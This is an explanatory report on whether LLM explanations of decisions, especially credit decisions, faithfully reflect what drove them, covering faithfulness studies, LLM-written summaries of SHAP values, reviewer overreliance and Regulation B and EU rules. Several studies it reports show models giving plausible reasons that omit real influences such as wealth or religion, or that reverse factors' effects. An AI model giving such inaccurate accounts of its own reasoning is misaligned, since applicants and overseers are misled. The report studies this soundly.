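K is the number of alternative values for the concept, P₀(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and Pₖ(y) is its probability after the k-th edit. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For the nursing question, swapping the genders changes the probabilities from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.30, so the effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42.

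The *explanation-implied effect* (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and its edited versions. For gender it is 0. The faithfulness score is the Pearson correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question:

F = corr(CE, EE)

A score near 1 means that explanations often mention the influential concepts and rarely mention the others. Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the concepts and write the edits, and collected 50 answers to each version of a question. Because the resulting estimates were noisy, they used a statistical model that pools information across questions.

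One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must say which man is "generally incompetent", or that the answer is undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
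| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Which man was rich | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| **Faithfulness score** | **0.72** | | **−0.34** | |

Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and explained that the scene was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the words about wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had therefore helped produce the cautious answer, probably because of safety training, but this was missing from the explanations. When the researchers instead swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent. This was a bias against the rich man, and the explanations obscured it.

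GPT-3.5 still scored 0.72 on this question, although its explanations almost never mentioned one of the two concepts that mattered.

Over 30 questions about social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. Over 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The 90% intervals are about 0.6 wide, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Omissions also occurred outside sensitive subjects. For one patient, Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental status on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answers (0.32), but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

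The causal effects here are also estimates, though simpler ones than Shapley values. The size of an effect depends on the alternative values used in the edits, much as a SHAP value depends on its background data. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, and GPT-4o's edits sometimes contained errors. When *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied the same editing method to breast-cancer records, the edits produced medically inconsistent patient records.

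### Unmentioned influences on loan approval

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied the idea to seven LLMs acting as loan officers, which approved or rejected 2,500 synthetic applications. A separate LLM read a small sample of the applications, but none of the decisions, and suggested facts that might affect the outcome. For each fact, their software wrote two versions of an application that differed only in that fact, and tested whether decisions changed more often in one direction than the other. It reported a fact as an unmentioned influence if the effect was statistically significant and the loan-officer model cited the fact in at most 30% of the responses where the decision had changed.

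Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one response and said in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. A compliance officer who read only one of the two responses would have seen nothing odd.

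That example shows how easily a model can write a financial reason for either decision, but it does not prove that religion decided that case. The published effect and p-value imply that the decision changed in about 350 of the 2,500 pairs, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Many of these changes could be chance, since each version got only one response. Where religion made no difference, leaving it out of the explanation was correct. The surplus of about 90 decisions in favour of the minority religion is the evidence of a hidden influence, but nobody can identify which decisions religion changed.

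### Teaching a model what to prefer

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and drew five random weights between −100 and +100 for each one. For Macbeth, the weights covered attributes such as ceiling height and square footage. Each decision-maker chose whichever of two options had the higher total:

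score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

where aᵢ is an option's value on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight on that attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training data contained the choices but never the weights.

The models then made new choices, and a logistic regression on those choices estimated the weights they had learned. In separate sessions, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute. They repeated the question ten times and averaged the answers.

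| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with the intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights with the learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Original model's reports with the learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The bottom row controls for guessing. The original models, which had not seen the choices, gave reports almost unrelated to the learned weights, so common sense about condos cannot explain the 0.54 and 0.50. Because the sessions were separate, a model also could not work out the weights by looking back at its own choices.

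To train the models in self-report, Plunkett and colleagues showed them the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new decision-makers whose preferences they had not trained into the models, so the models used their existing ideas of what such a character would want. Accuracy on these rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The control is weaker here because common sense could help with both the choices and the reports. The best result the researchers cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

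With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights; with 0.74, they account for about 55%. Some of the remaining variation is error in the estimates, which are based on 50 choices per decision-maker. The results show that a model can describe numerical influences it never saw written down, but they apply to a general rule for each decision-maker, not to the reason for one choice.

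### Predicting the next decision from the explanation

A different kind of test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. If the applicant's debt ratio caused the model to reject her, a reader who knows this should be better at guessing the model's decision on a similar applicant with less debt. Researchers can check the guesses by running the model on the second applicant, and they don't need to know the true cause of the first decision.

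*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing. Five other LLMs saw a record and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a real record that differed in at most two features. They did this with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

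gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. But about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. GPT-5.2's rate was 7.7%.

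The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The drop was statistically significant in all five families, and the researchers see it as evidence of self-knowledge. Yet the replacement explanations still delivered 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit evidently came from a sensible account of the case that any capable model could have written.

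Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found that explanations written after the answer were less helpful for predicting a model's other answers than chains of thought. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and another LLM predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised exact matches between predicted and actual answers by 3 to 4 percentage points, while chains of thought raised them by 18 to 24. Much of the larger gain came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2.

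### Training models to describe themselves

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in real conversations instead of planting it. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An LLM investigator ran thousands of such experiments, which gave the researchers verified answers to questions of the form "would this edit change what you did?"

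Two Qwen models were trained to answer questions about themselves. Both improved, including on questions about planted hints, which were not in the training data. But they did no better than Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the same transcripts. When the models were trained to write open-ended explanations, the larger one became better at attributing its answer to a hint (from 59% to 68%), but the smaller one did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

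Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and each other. Each model learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself. By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a suitably trained model explains itself better than other models can explain it, even when they are more capable. Both results may hold because the tasks differ. The 2025 paper includes questions about a model's internal features, which an outsider cannot read from a transcript.

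Such training does not necessarily go out of date when the model's behaviour changes. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that explanations can follow the model's current behaviour even when some of the training labels disagree with it. In its test on Qwen3-8B, this worked when at least 70% of the labels matched the model's current behaviour, and accuracy collapsed at 60% or below.

### Self-knowledge or a sensible guess

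A model could report its reasons accurately in several ways. It might draw on the computation behind the decision or simulate it, as Madsen and colleagues suggest, or it might retrieve a general fact about its preferences that it stored during training. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim to know which of these their models did. They note that learning the preferences could have taught the models to report them without inspecting their internal states.

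A model can give a merely sensible answer by relying only on feature names and the human explanations in its training data. People do something similar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons that were demonstrably not the causes of their choices.

Evidence is mixed on whether models have *privileged access*, meaning information that only the model itself can reach. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models judged the randomness setting of their own output no better than they judged that of other models' output. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which a model predicted labels calculated from its own internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better, so the model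 could have succeeded without examining those states.

Singh and colleagues revisited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had altered their internal states. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. In these trials, four open models often reported that their internal states had been altered, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than an internal change specifically.

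Accurate reports are useful to a lender even if they do not come from introspection, but their source affects when they will be wrong. A model that guesses from general knowledge will miss any unusual preference it has. If it instead relies on a stored fact about its usual preferences, it will miss a cause peculiar to one applicant.

### How close this comes to a credit decision

A planted hint is a poor stand-in for a credit factor such as card utilisation. The hint should not influence the decision and can change the answer by itself, whereas card utilisation is a legitimate factor that overlaps with other features and usually shifts the score incrementally. An explanation that omits a hint the model used is clearly incomplete, but whether a sentence explaining a loan refusal should mention the second or third factor is a matter of judgement.

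The random preferences are closer in form to lending, because several attributes add up to a decision. But Plunkett and colleagues designed them so that common sense would not help, whereas in credit it is usually right. A model that guessed would name a genuine risk factor for most applicants and appear well informed. A lender that uses an LLM through a prompt also lacks the benefit of the training used in the study. The most relevant figures are probably the 0.40 and 0.46 for existing preferences, which suggest a moderate ability to report general tendencies.

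The loan-approval experiment uses a relevant task, but its applicants are synthetic. Its clearest example concerns religion, which developers discourage models from using, so models' failure to mention it may not predict whether they would omit an ordinary feature such as card utilisation. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also reports high rates of misleading explanations for some ordinary features.

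## Written summaries of attribution scores, and how readers use explanations

Many firms make credit decisions with a conventional model and use an LLM only to turn each decision's SHAP values into a paragraph for a loan officer or customer. The LLM doesn't make the decision, so it doesn't matter whether it can accurately report its own reasoning. Errors are also easier to find than in a self-explanation, because a reviewer can check each sentence against the SHAP values.

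### From a table of scores to a paragraph

The software scores the application, computes the attributions and selects the few largest. It puts these in a prompt with the applicant's details and instructions on content and style, and the LLM writes the text. The prompt must include the applicant's details because a SHAP value of −0.18 for card utilisation does not show that the applicant has used 92% of her limit.

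Suppose a conventional model had refused the invented applicant, with attributions of −0.18 for card utilisation, −0.09 for the debt-to-income ratio and +0.03 for income. An LLM might write, "We declined your application because your debt-to-income ratio is high and your income is modest, which suggests that new repayments would strain your budget." This leaves out card utilisation, the most important factor, and counts income against the applicant when it slightly helped. The LLM also made up the reason about a strained budget, since SHAP values do not show why a model responds to a feature. Nor does the sentence mention that the small value for income might change sign with different background data.

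Invented causes can be hard to spot. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for LLMs, uses a fictional loan refusal to illustrate the strengths of written summaries of attribution scores. The SHAP values are −0.35 for a credit score of 580, −0.25 for income, −0.15 for existing debt and +0.10 for length of employment. The summary tells the applicant that the credit score is below a "minimum threshold", but the SHAP values contain no threshold. The summary also leaves out the debt, and it advises that a better credit score and a higher income would probably help, which SHAP values cannot establish.

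### One refusal, checked claim by claim

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (August 2026), Pratama and Tseng built a system of this kind and audited its output. They combined five models to predict defaults in a public dataset of 32,581 consumer loans, then averaged SHAP and LIME scores for each applicant. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote each explanation from a prompt containing the applicant's record, the probability of default, and the four largest averages with their directions.

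The audit has three checks:

- **Membership:** every feature named in the text was among those supplied.
- **Direction:** the text and the scores agree on whether each named feature raised or lowered the risk.
- **Coverage:** the text names the feature with the largest score.

The paper applies them to one case. A 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the model predicted a 94% probability of default. The loan amount had the largest score, nearly three times the next one, but Phi-2's explanation did not mention it. The explanation attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership and choice of venture, although all of these except home ownership had lowered the predicted risk.

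The explanation therefore failed all three checks, and three of its four claims about direction were wrong. Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that one case cannot provide an error rate, and they recommend repeating the audit on several hundred applicants.

One passage in the paper overstates the failure by describing Phi-2 as reversing three of the four drivers it received. One of the three was age, which was not among those four. Phi-2 apparently generated a direction for age without a score, so at most two of the reversals contradicted numbers in its prompt.

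Pratama and Tseng suggest that the LLM relied on general ideas about credit, such as that venture loans are risky, over the scores. They also blame unstable attributions, because the score for income had the same sign for only 53 of the 100 applicants they examined. They compare this to a coin flip, but SHAP measures each applicant's income against an average, so a model that always treats income the same way could produce a similar split.

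The disagreement between SHAP and LIME is better evidence of uncertainty. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently (a Kendall correlation of 0.43), and they shared only one of their top three. Averaging their scores can produce a ranking that matches neither method, and the LLM received the averaged ranking without any warning. The four features in the prompt accounted for only 72% of an applicant's total attribution on average, so even a perfect summary of them would have left out more than a quarter.

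A faithful summary could also omit facts that matter to the applicant. A record of past defaults ranked 16th of 17 features, because the loan grade already reflected it. An explanation written from these scores would probably mention the grade but not the defaults.

### How often the summaries are wrong

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* reports the missing error rates. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens had five LLMs explain 400 unfavourable decisions, 100 from each of four datasets on German loans, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and US law school applicants. Each prompt listed the three features with the largest SHAP values and their directions. Another LLM, Grok 4.20, extracted the claims from each explanation without seeing the correct answers, and the researchers compared these claims with the prompt. They checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 entirely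 correct.

The table shows the percentage of claims that were correct:

| LLM | Feature values | Directions | Directions, German loans only | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 60.5 | 72.5 |

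On the German loans, Claude reversed the direction of a feature's effect about six times in 100 explanations, while GPT-4o-mini averaged about one reversal per explanation. Omissions were rarer. The two small models mentioned 91% and 95% of the top features, and the others mentioned at least 98%. A bank that runs a small model on its own servers to protect customer data may therefore send out less accurate explanations.

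In 86% of the reversals, the LLM presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad outcome. For a third of the school students, all three top features were favourable. In these cases, two of the LLMs described strengths as faults, for example by telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". The prompt was part of the cause, because it called for reasons for a bad outcome but supplied none. A lender could avoid this by selecting the features that counted most against the applicant instead of those with the largest attribution scores overall.

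These errors can affect some groups more than others even if the LLM treats everyone alike. In the employee data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases. Because 53% of women had this level of experience, compared with 26% of men, GPT-4o-mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding employees' sex from the LLM would not fix this, because the errors are tied to work experience.

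Claude and GPT-4.1 showed no significant group differences in accuracy. In the law school data, however, Claude stated that race and gender had played no part in the decision in 38% of explanations for non-white applicants and 12% for white applicants. Explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with this disclaimer mentioned fewer of the applicant's other features (11% versus 24%). Removing race and gender from the prompt almost eliminated the disclaimer.

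### Templates and automatic checks

A firm can avoid most of these errors by filling in a fixed template, such as "The factors that lowered your score most were ___ and ___", from the SHAP table. The software cannot reverse a direction or invent a cause unless someone programs it wrongly. Pratama and Tseng propose a compromise in which the LLM writes the text, software runs the three checks, and a template replaces any text that fails.

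They say these checks take microseconds and need no further model calls. That is realistic if the text has a fixed format, but in free prose, software must first recognise that calling a negative bank balance "a red flag" is a claim about the direction of its effect. Researchers who check such text in bulk have used another LLM for this, which makes its own mistakes.

A checking step can also send errors back for correction. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tested this on 100 explanations from an older DeepSeek model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the claims from each one, a simple program compared them with the SHAP table, and Claude rewrote any explanation with errors. The number of unfaithful explanations fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two. The feedback named only the feature and the type of error. More detailed instructions worked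 less well, leaving eight or nine unfaithful explanations. Adding an LLM to improve the text's flow made the rankings less accurate on four of the five datasets.

The final count of three comes from the same checker that guided the rewrites, so any explanation it wrongly marked as correct would count as a success. He and Martens argue that this mistake is rare, based on earlier validation work. They more often saw the checker flag correct explanations as wrong.

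Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, checked the results by hand. Their three open models, with 14 to 30 billion parameters, made errors in 22% to 41% of explanations. In the best pairing, one model wrote 940 explanations, 209 of them faulty, and a second model decided which to accept. The second model blocked 182 of the faulty explanations according to the paper's table, or 164 according to its text. By the table's figures, 27 of the 740 accepted explanations (3.6%) were faulty. The results depended heavily on which model did the checking, since another model blocked only nine of the same 209.

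These results support the claim that checks can remove most mismatches between a summary and its attributions. But a summary that passes will still repeat any fault in the attributions, such as a sign that changes with the choice of background data. Advice such as "paying down your cards would help" still has to be tested on the credit model itself.

For a short list of reasons, a template seems safer than an LLM. The main argument for LLM prose is readability. Mermigkis and colleagues found that their best model lowered the reading level from postgraduate to about the end of secondary school, but they compared the model's text with raw attribution output. A well-written template might be just as readable.

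### Which wording helps predict the model?

In a June 2026 experiment on predicting a model's next answer from its explanation, Hong and Roth also tested several ways of putting attributions into words. GPT-5-mini made the predictions for 1,204 pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair were about the same passage. To find which parts of the passage mattered, the researchers used an attribution method that alters the passage and records how the answer changes. They then either used a template to quote the most important sentence, word or both, or had GPT-4o-mini rewrite this evidence as one fluent sentence.

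| Explanation | Gain in exact predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Template with the top sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Template with the top sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Model's reasons after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attributions rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Template with the top word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Quoted sentences did better than the reasons models wrote after answering. Those reasons are the closest equivalent to what a loan officer gets by asking a model "why?" Rewriting the attributions as fluent prose removed most of the benefit.

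However, the comparison favors the quotations because the prompts did not show GPT-5-mini the passage, so a quoted sentence could have contained the answer to the second question. For Llama 3, a random sentence improved predictions by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked sentence. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions, the top-ranked sentence added only 3.9 points, while the model's reasoning added 17.9. The study also had no human participants, and a loan record has no sentences to quote. Still, the study shows that fluent wording does not necessarily make an explanation more informative.

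### More confidence, fewer errors caught

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of credit decisions on 8,860 UK adults for the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator. Participants judged five invented decisions by an algorithm they knew could make mistakes, and earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals.

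Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm. The second, which is closest to a summary of attributions, listed only the features the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the results for the data list and the change in percentage points for the others.

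| | Data list | Features used | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Caught an error in the data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Caught overreliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Caught failure to use a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Considered the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

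In the unused-feature case, the algorithm ignored an income of £280,000. About half of the people who saw the data list challenged the refusal, compared with about 40% of those who saw only the features used. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may distract people from the error. It may also lead them to check whether the algorithm followed its own logic instead of whether that logic made sense.

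No LLM wrote these explanations, and the participants were consumers, not bank staff. Every participant received an explanation, so the experiment only compares kinds of explanation. It still reveals a risk that automatic checks would miss. Although the explanations described the algorithm accurately, participants who received more detail about how it worked were worse at noticing what it had ignored.

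Experiments with LLM-written text show a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in an LLM's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" strongly reduced their confidence, so a summary that omits the uncertainty in its attributions is likely to make readers overconfident.

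Explanations can also increase agreement with wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to rely on an LLM, whether its answer was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a follow-up question. When the LLM gave a wrong answer with an explanation, participants answered correctly only 17.2% of the time, less often than when it gave a wrong answer without one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work with the same pattern. It also cites a study in which showing the AI's confidence made people's trust more appropriate but did not improve their decisions.

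Other forms of help can cause overconfidence too. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with AI assistance were too confident in their wrong judgements, but explanations produced less confidence than retrieved source material did.

*LLM4Trust* (2026), a small study, found a clear benefit from LLM explanations. They raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25% among 20 volunteers answering 12 questions that required them to evaluate trust. This is compatible with the other results, because explanations that make people agree more with an AI will improve accuracy when the AI is usually right. The benefit may not carry over to compliance reviewers, who have to find the cases where the AI is wrong.

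### Little evidence on professional reviewers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether auditors, model validators or compliance officers can spot errors in LLM-written credit explanations. The evidence on other professionals gives little reason to assume that expertise is enough to catch such errors.

Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and another explanation tool, and surveyed 197 more. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. A validation team that replaces LLM prose with SHAP plots may therefore misunderstand the plots too.

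Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. The study compared fair and biased advice rather than different explanations, so it is evidence about human oversight in general.

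Reviewers may also choose not to read an explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could choose to see why an AI system had rated one borrower riskier than another, which might have revealed the influence of race or gender. Many declined to look, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment. A lender that relies on staff to catch bad reasons should therefore record whether they open the explanations and check whether its bonus scheme discourages this.

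## What the law and supervisors require of a stated reason

A refused applicant may have a legal claim over a wrong reason even if everyone at the lender found it convincing. US law has the clearest rule, Regulation B, which requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, and the AI Act adds further duties. US banking agencies also publish guidance on managing model risk, but it excludes generative AI.

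None of these rules requires SHAP or any other attribution method. The answers in the last column are partly interpretation, because no court appears to have ruled on a reason written by an LLM.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does an unfaithful but plausible reason satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | In force | No |
| GDPR, Article 15 (EU) | In force | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Applies since 2 August 2026, but probably not to existing systems | Probably not |
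| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (EU) | Apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | They cover design and oversight, not the reason itself |
| Model risk guidance (US) | In effect since April 2026, not binding | It sets no standard for reasons |

### Accurate reasons under Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application. This *adverse action notice* must either state the reasons or explain her right to request them. The reasons must include the principal ones. A statement that she failed to reach the qualifying score, or that the refusal followed the lender's internal policies, is not specific enough.

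The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is close to what researchers mean by faithfulness, and a merely plausible reason is not enough. The lender must give the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as in the commentary's example of a car's age. If the invented applicant's score had depended on the loan being for her wedding, the notice would have to give the purpose of the loan as a reason.

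The commentary requires less detail. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. If an LLM mistook the direction of an effect, the error would therefore matter only if it put a favourable factor on the list, such as the applicant's income, which raised her score. The regulation does not specify how many reasons to give, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

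### The applicant's notice

Suppose the lender sends the applicant a notice that gives only the LLM's stated reason, her high debt-to-income ratio. The ratio did lower her score, so the notice cites a real factor. But card utilisation lowered her score about twice as much, and the commentary forbids leaving out any principal reason for the refusal, so on those figures the notice does not comply. Adding utilisation would correct it, and the commentary has no rule about the order of reasons.

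The lender might reply that its LLM is not a scoring system. Regulation B distinguishes scoring systems, which lenders derive statistically from past borrowers, from *judgmental* systems, such as an underwriter reading a file. An LLM that has seen none of the lender's past loans is arguably a judgmental system. Under a judgmental system, the reasons must relate to the factors that the person making the decision actually reviewed. The LLM had the whole record in its prompt, so the lender could argue that the debt ratio was among the factors reviewed.

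This defence looks weak, because the requirements to give the principal reasons and to describe them accurately apply to both kinds of system. It does point to a real inconsistency, since lenders have long relied on underwriters' own accounts of their decisions, although people also misreport their reasons. But a lender can rerun an LLM with one fact changed, which it can't do with an underwriter. A lender that had seen the attributions and still sent the LLM's reason would be in a particularly poor position.

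Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors, including computer malfunctions, if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them. Whether a fluent but wrong reason counts as a malfunction is untested. A lender that had never checked its LLM's reasons would struggle to show that it had such procedures.

The checklists in the CFPB's sample notices include "excessive obligations in relation to income" but not card utilisation, so software that matches an LLM's explanation to the nearest box could turn a correct reason into a wrong one. Under the instructions for these forms (reprinted by CustomsMobile), ticking a box does not satisfy the notice requirement if the listed reasons are not the factors actually used. The lender should add utilisation to its form.

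A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may require the lender to disclose up to four key factors behind a credit score it used, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. Those factors might well include high card balances. Under the commentary, disclosing them does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal, so a correct list from the credit bureau would not fix the lender's own notice.

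The reasons must also come from the stage of the process that led to the refusal. If the 0.50 cut-off decided the applicant's case, they must come from the scoring. If she had passed and a loan officer had then refused her, they would have to come from the officer's review. Some lenders send borderline scores to an officer, and a refusal after such a review needs reasons from both stages. If a fixed rule had rejected her, such as one against recent bankruptcy, the notice would have to name that factor. A lender that asks its LLM to explain every refusal could therefore give reasons from the wrong stage, whether or not the LLM's explanations are faithful.

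### Two accepted ways to choose the reasons

The commentary describes two methods for choosing reasons from a scoring system and allows any other method that produces substantially similar results. Both methods compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, taken over applicants who only just passed in one method and over all applicants in the other. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons.

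The two methods can disagree. Suppose a conventional scorecard, which adds up points, had refused the applicant:

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 10 | 30 | **20** | 33 | 23 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 20 | 35 | 15 | 45 | **25** |
| Income | 35 | 30 | −5 | 32 | −3 |

The first method ranks utilisation highest, and the second ranks the debt ratio highest. A lender may use either under Regulation B, so a refusal need not have a single correct ranking of reasons. Here, a notice giving two reasons would be the same under both methods.

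Because the scorecard adds up points, these shortfalls are interventional SHAP values with the sign reversed, and the commentary's two methods correspond to two choices of background data. A lender that computes SHAP values for an additive scorecard with either group as the background data is therefore using one of these accepted methods.

An LLM does not assign points to each factor, so neither method applies directly, and it is unclear what results another method would have to resemble. The closest equivalent is probably to compute attributions against the same two groups of applicants. The attributions for the invented applicant used records with features missing, and a different comparison group might change their order. If the debt ratio ranked first against either of those groups, the lender could better defend a notice that listed it first. Leaving out utilisation would still be hard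 to justify unless its effect was minor. A self-explanation uses no comparison group, so it is difficult to defend as a method that produces similar results.

### What the withdrawn circulars changed

The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it said that a sample checklist is sufficient only if the lender discloses the specific, principal reasons for the decision.

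Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, argued that the second circular conflicted with existing law and created legal uncertainty. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

The withdrawal changed neither the Act nor Regulation B, and the official commentary still requires lenders to state their reasons accurately. There is no longer a current CFPB statement that a model's complexity is no excuse, but this still follows fairly directly from the commentary, because a lender that does not know its reasons cannot describe them accurately, and the commentary has no exception for complex models. How much detail a notice needs is more open to argument.

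The change may have a larger effect on enforcement. In 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million for discriminating against Armenian American credit card applicants, and found that employees had given some of them false reasons for refusal. The case shows that a false reason can be a violation, but the employees invented those reasons to hide discrimination, so it does not settle how the law treats an LLM's unintended mistake. No public enforcement action appears to concern a reason written by an LLM. Applicants can also sue under the Act, so a lender's risk does not depend only on the CFPB's priorities.

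### GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

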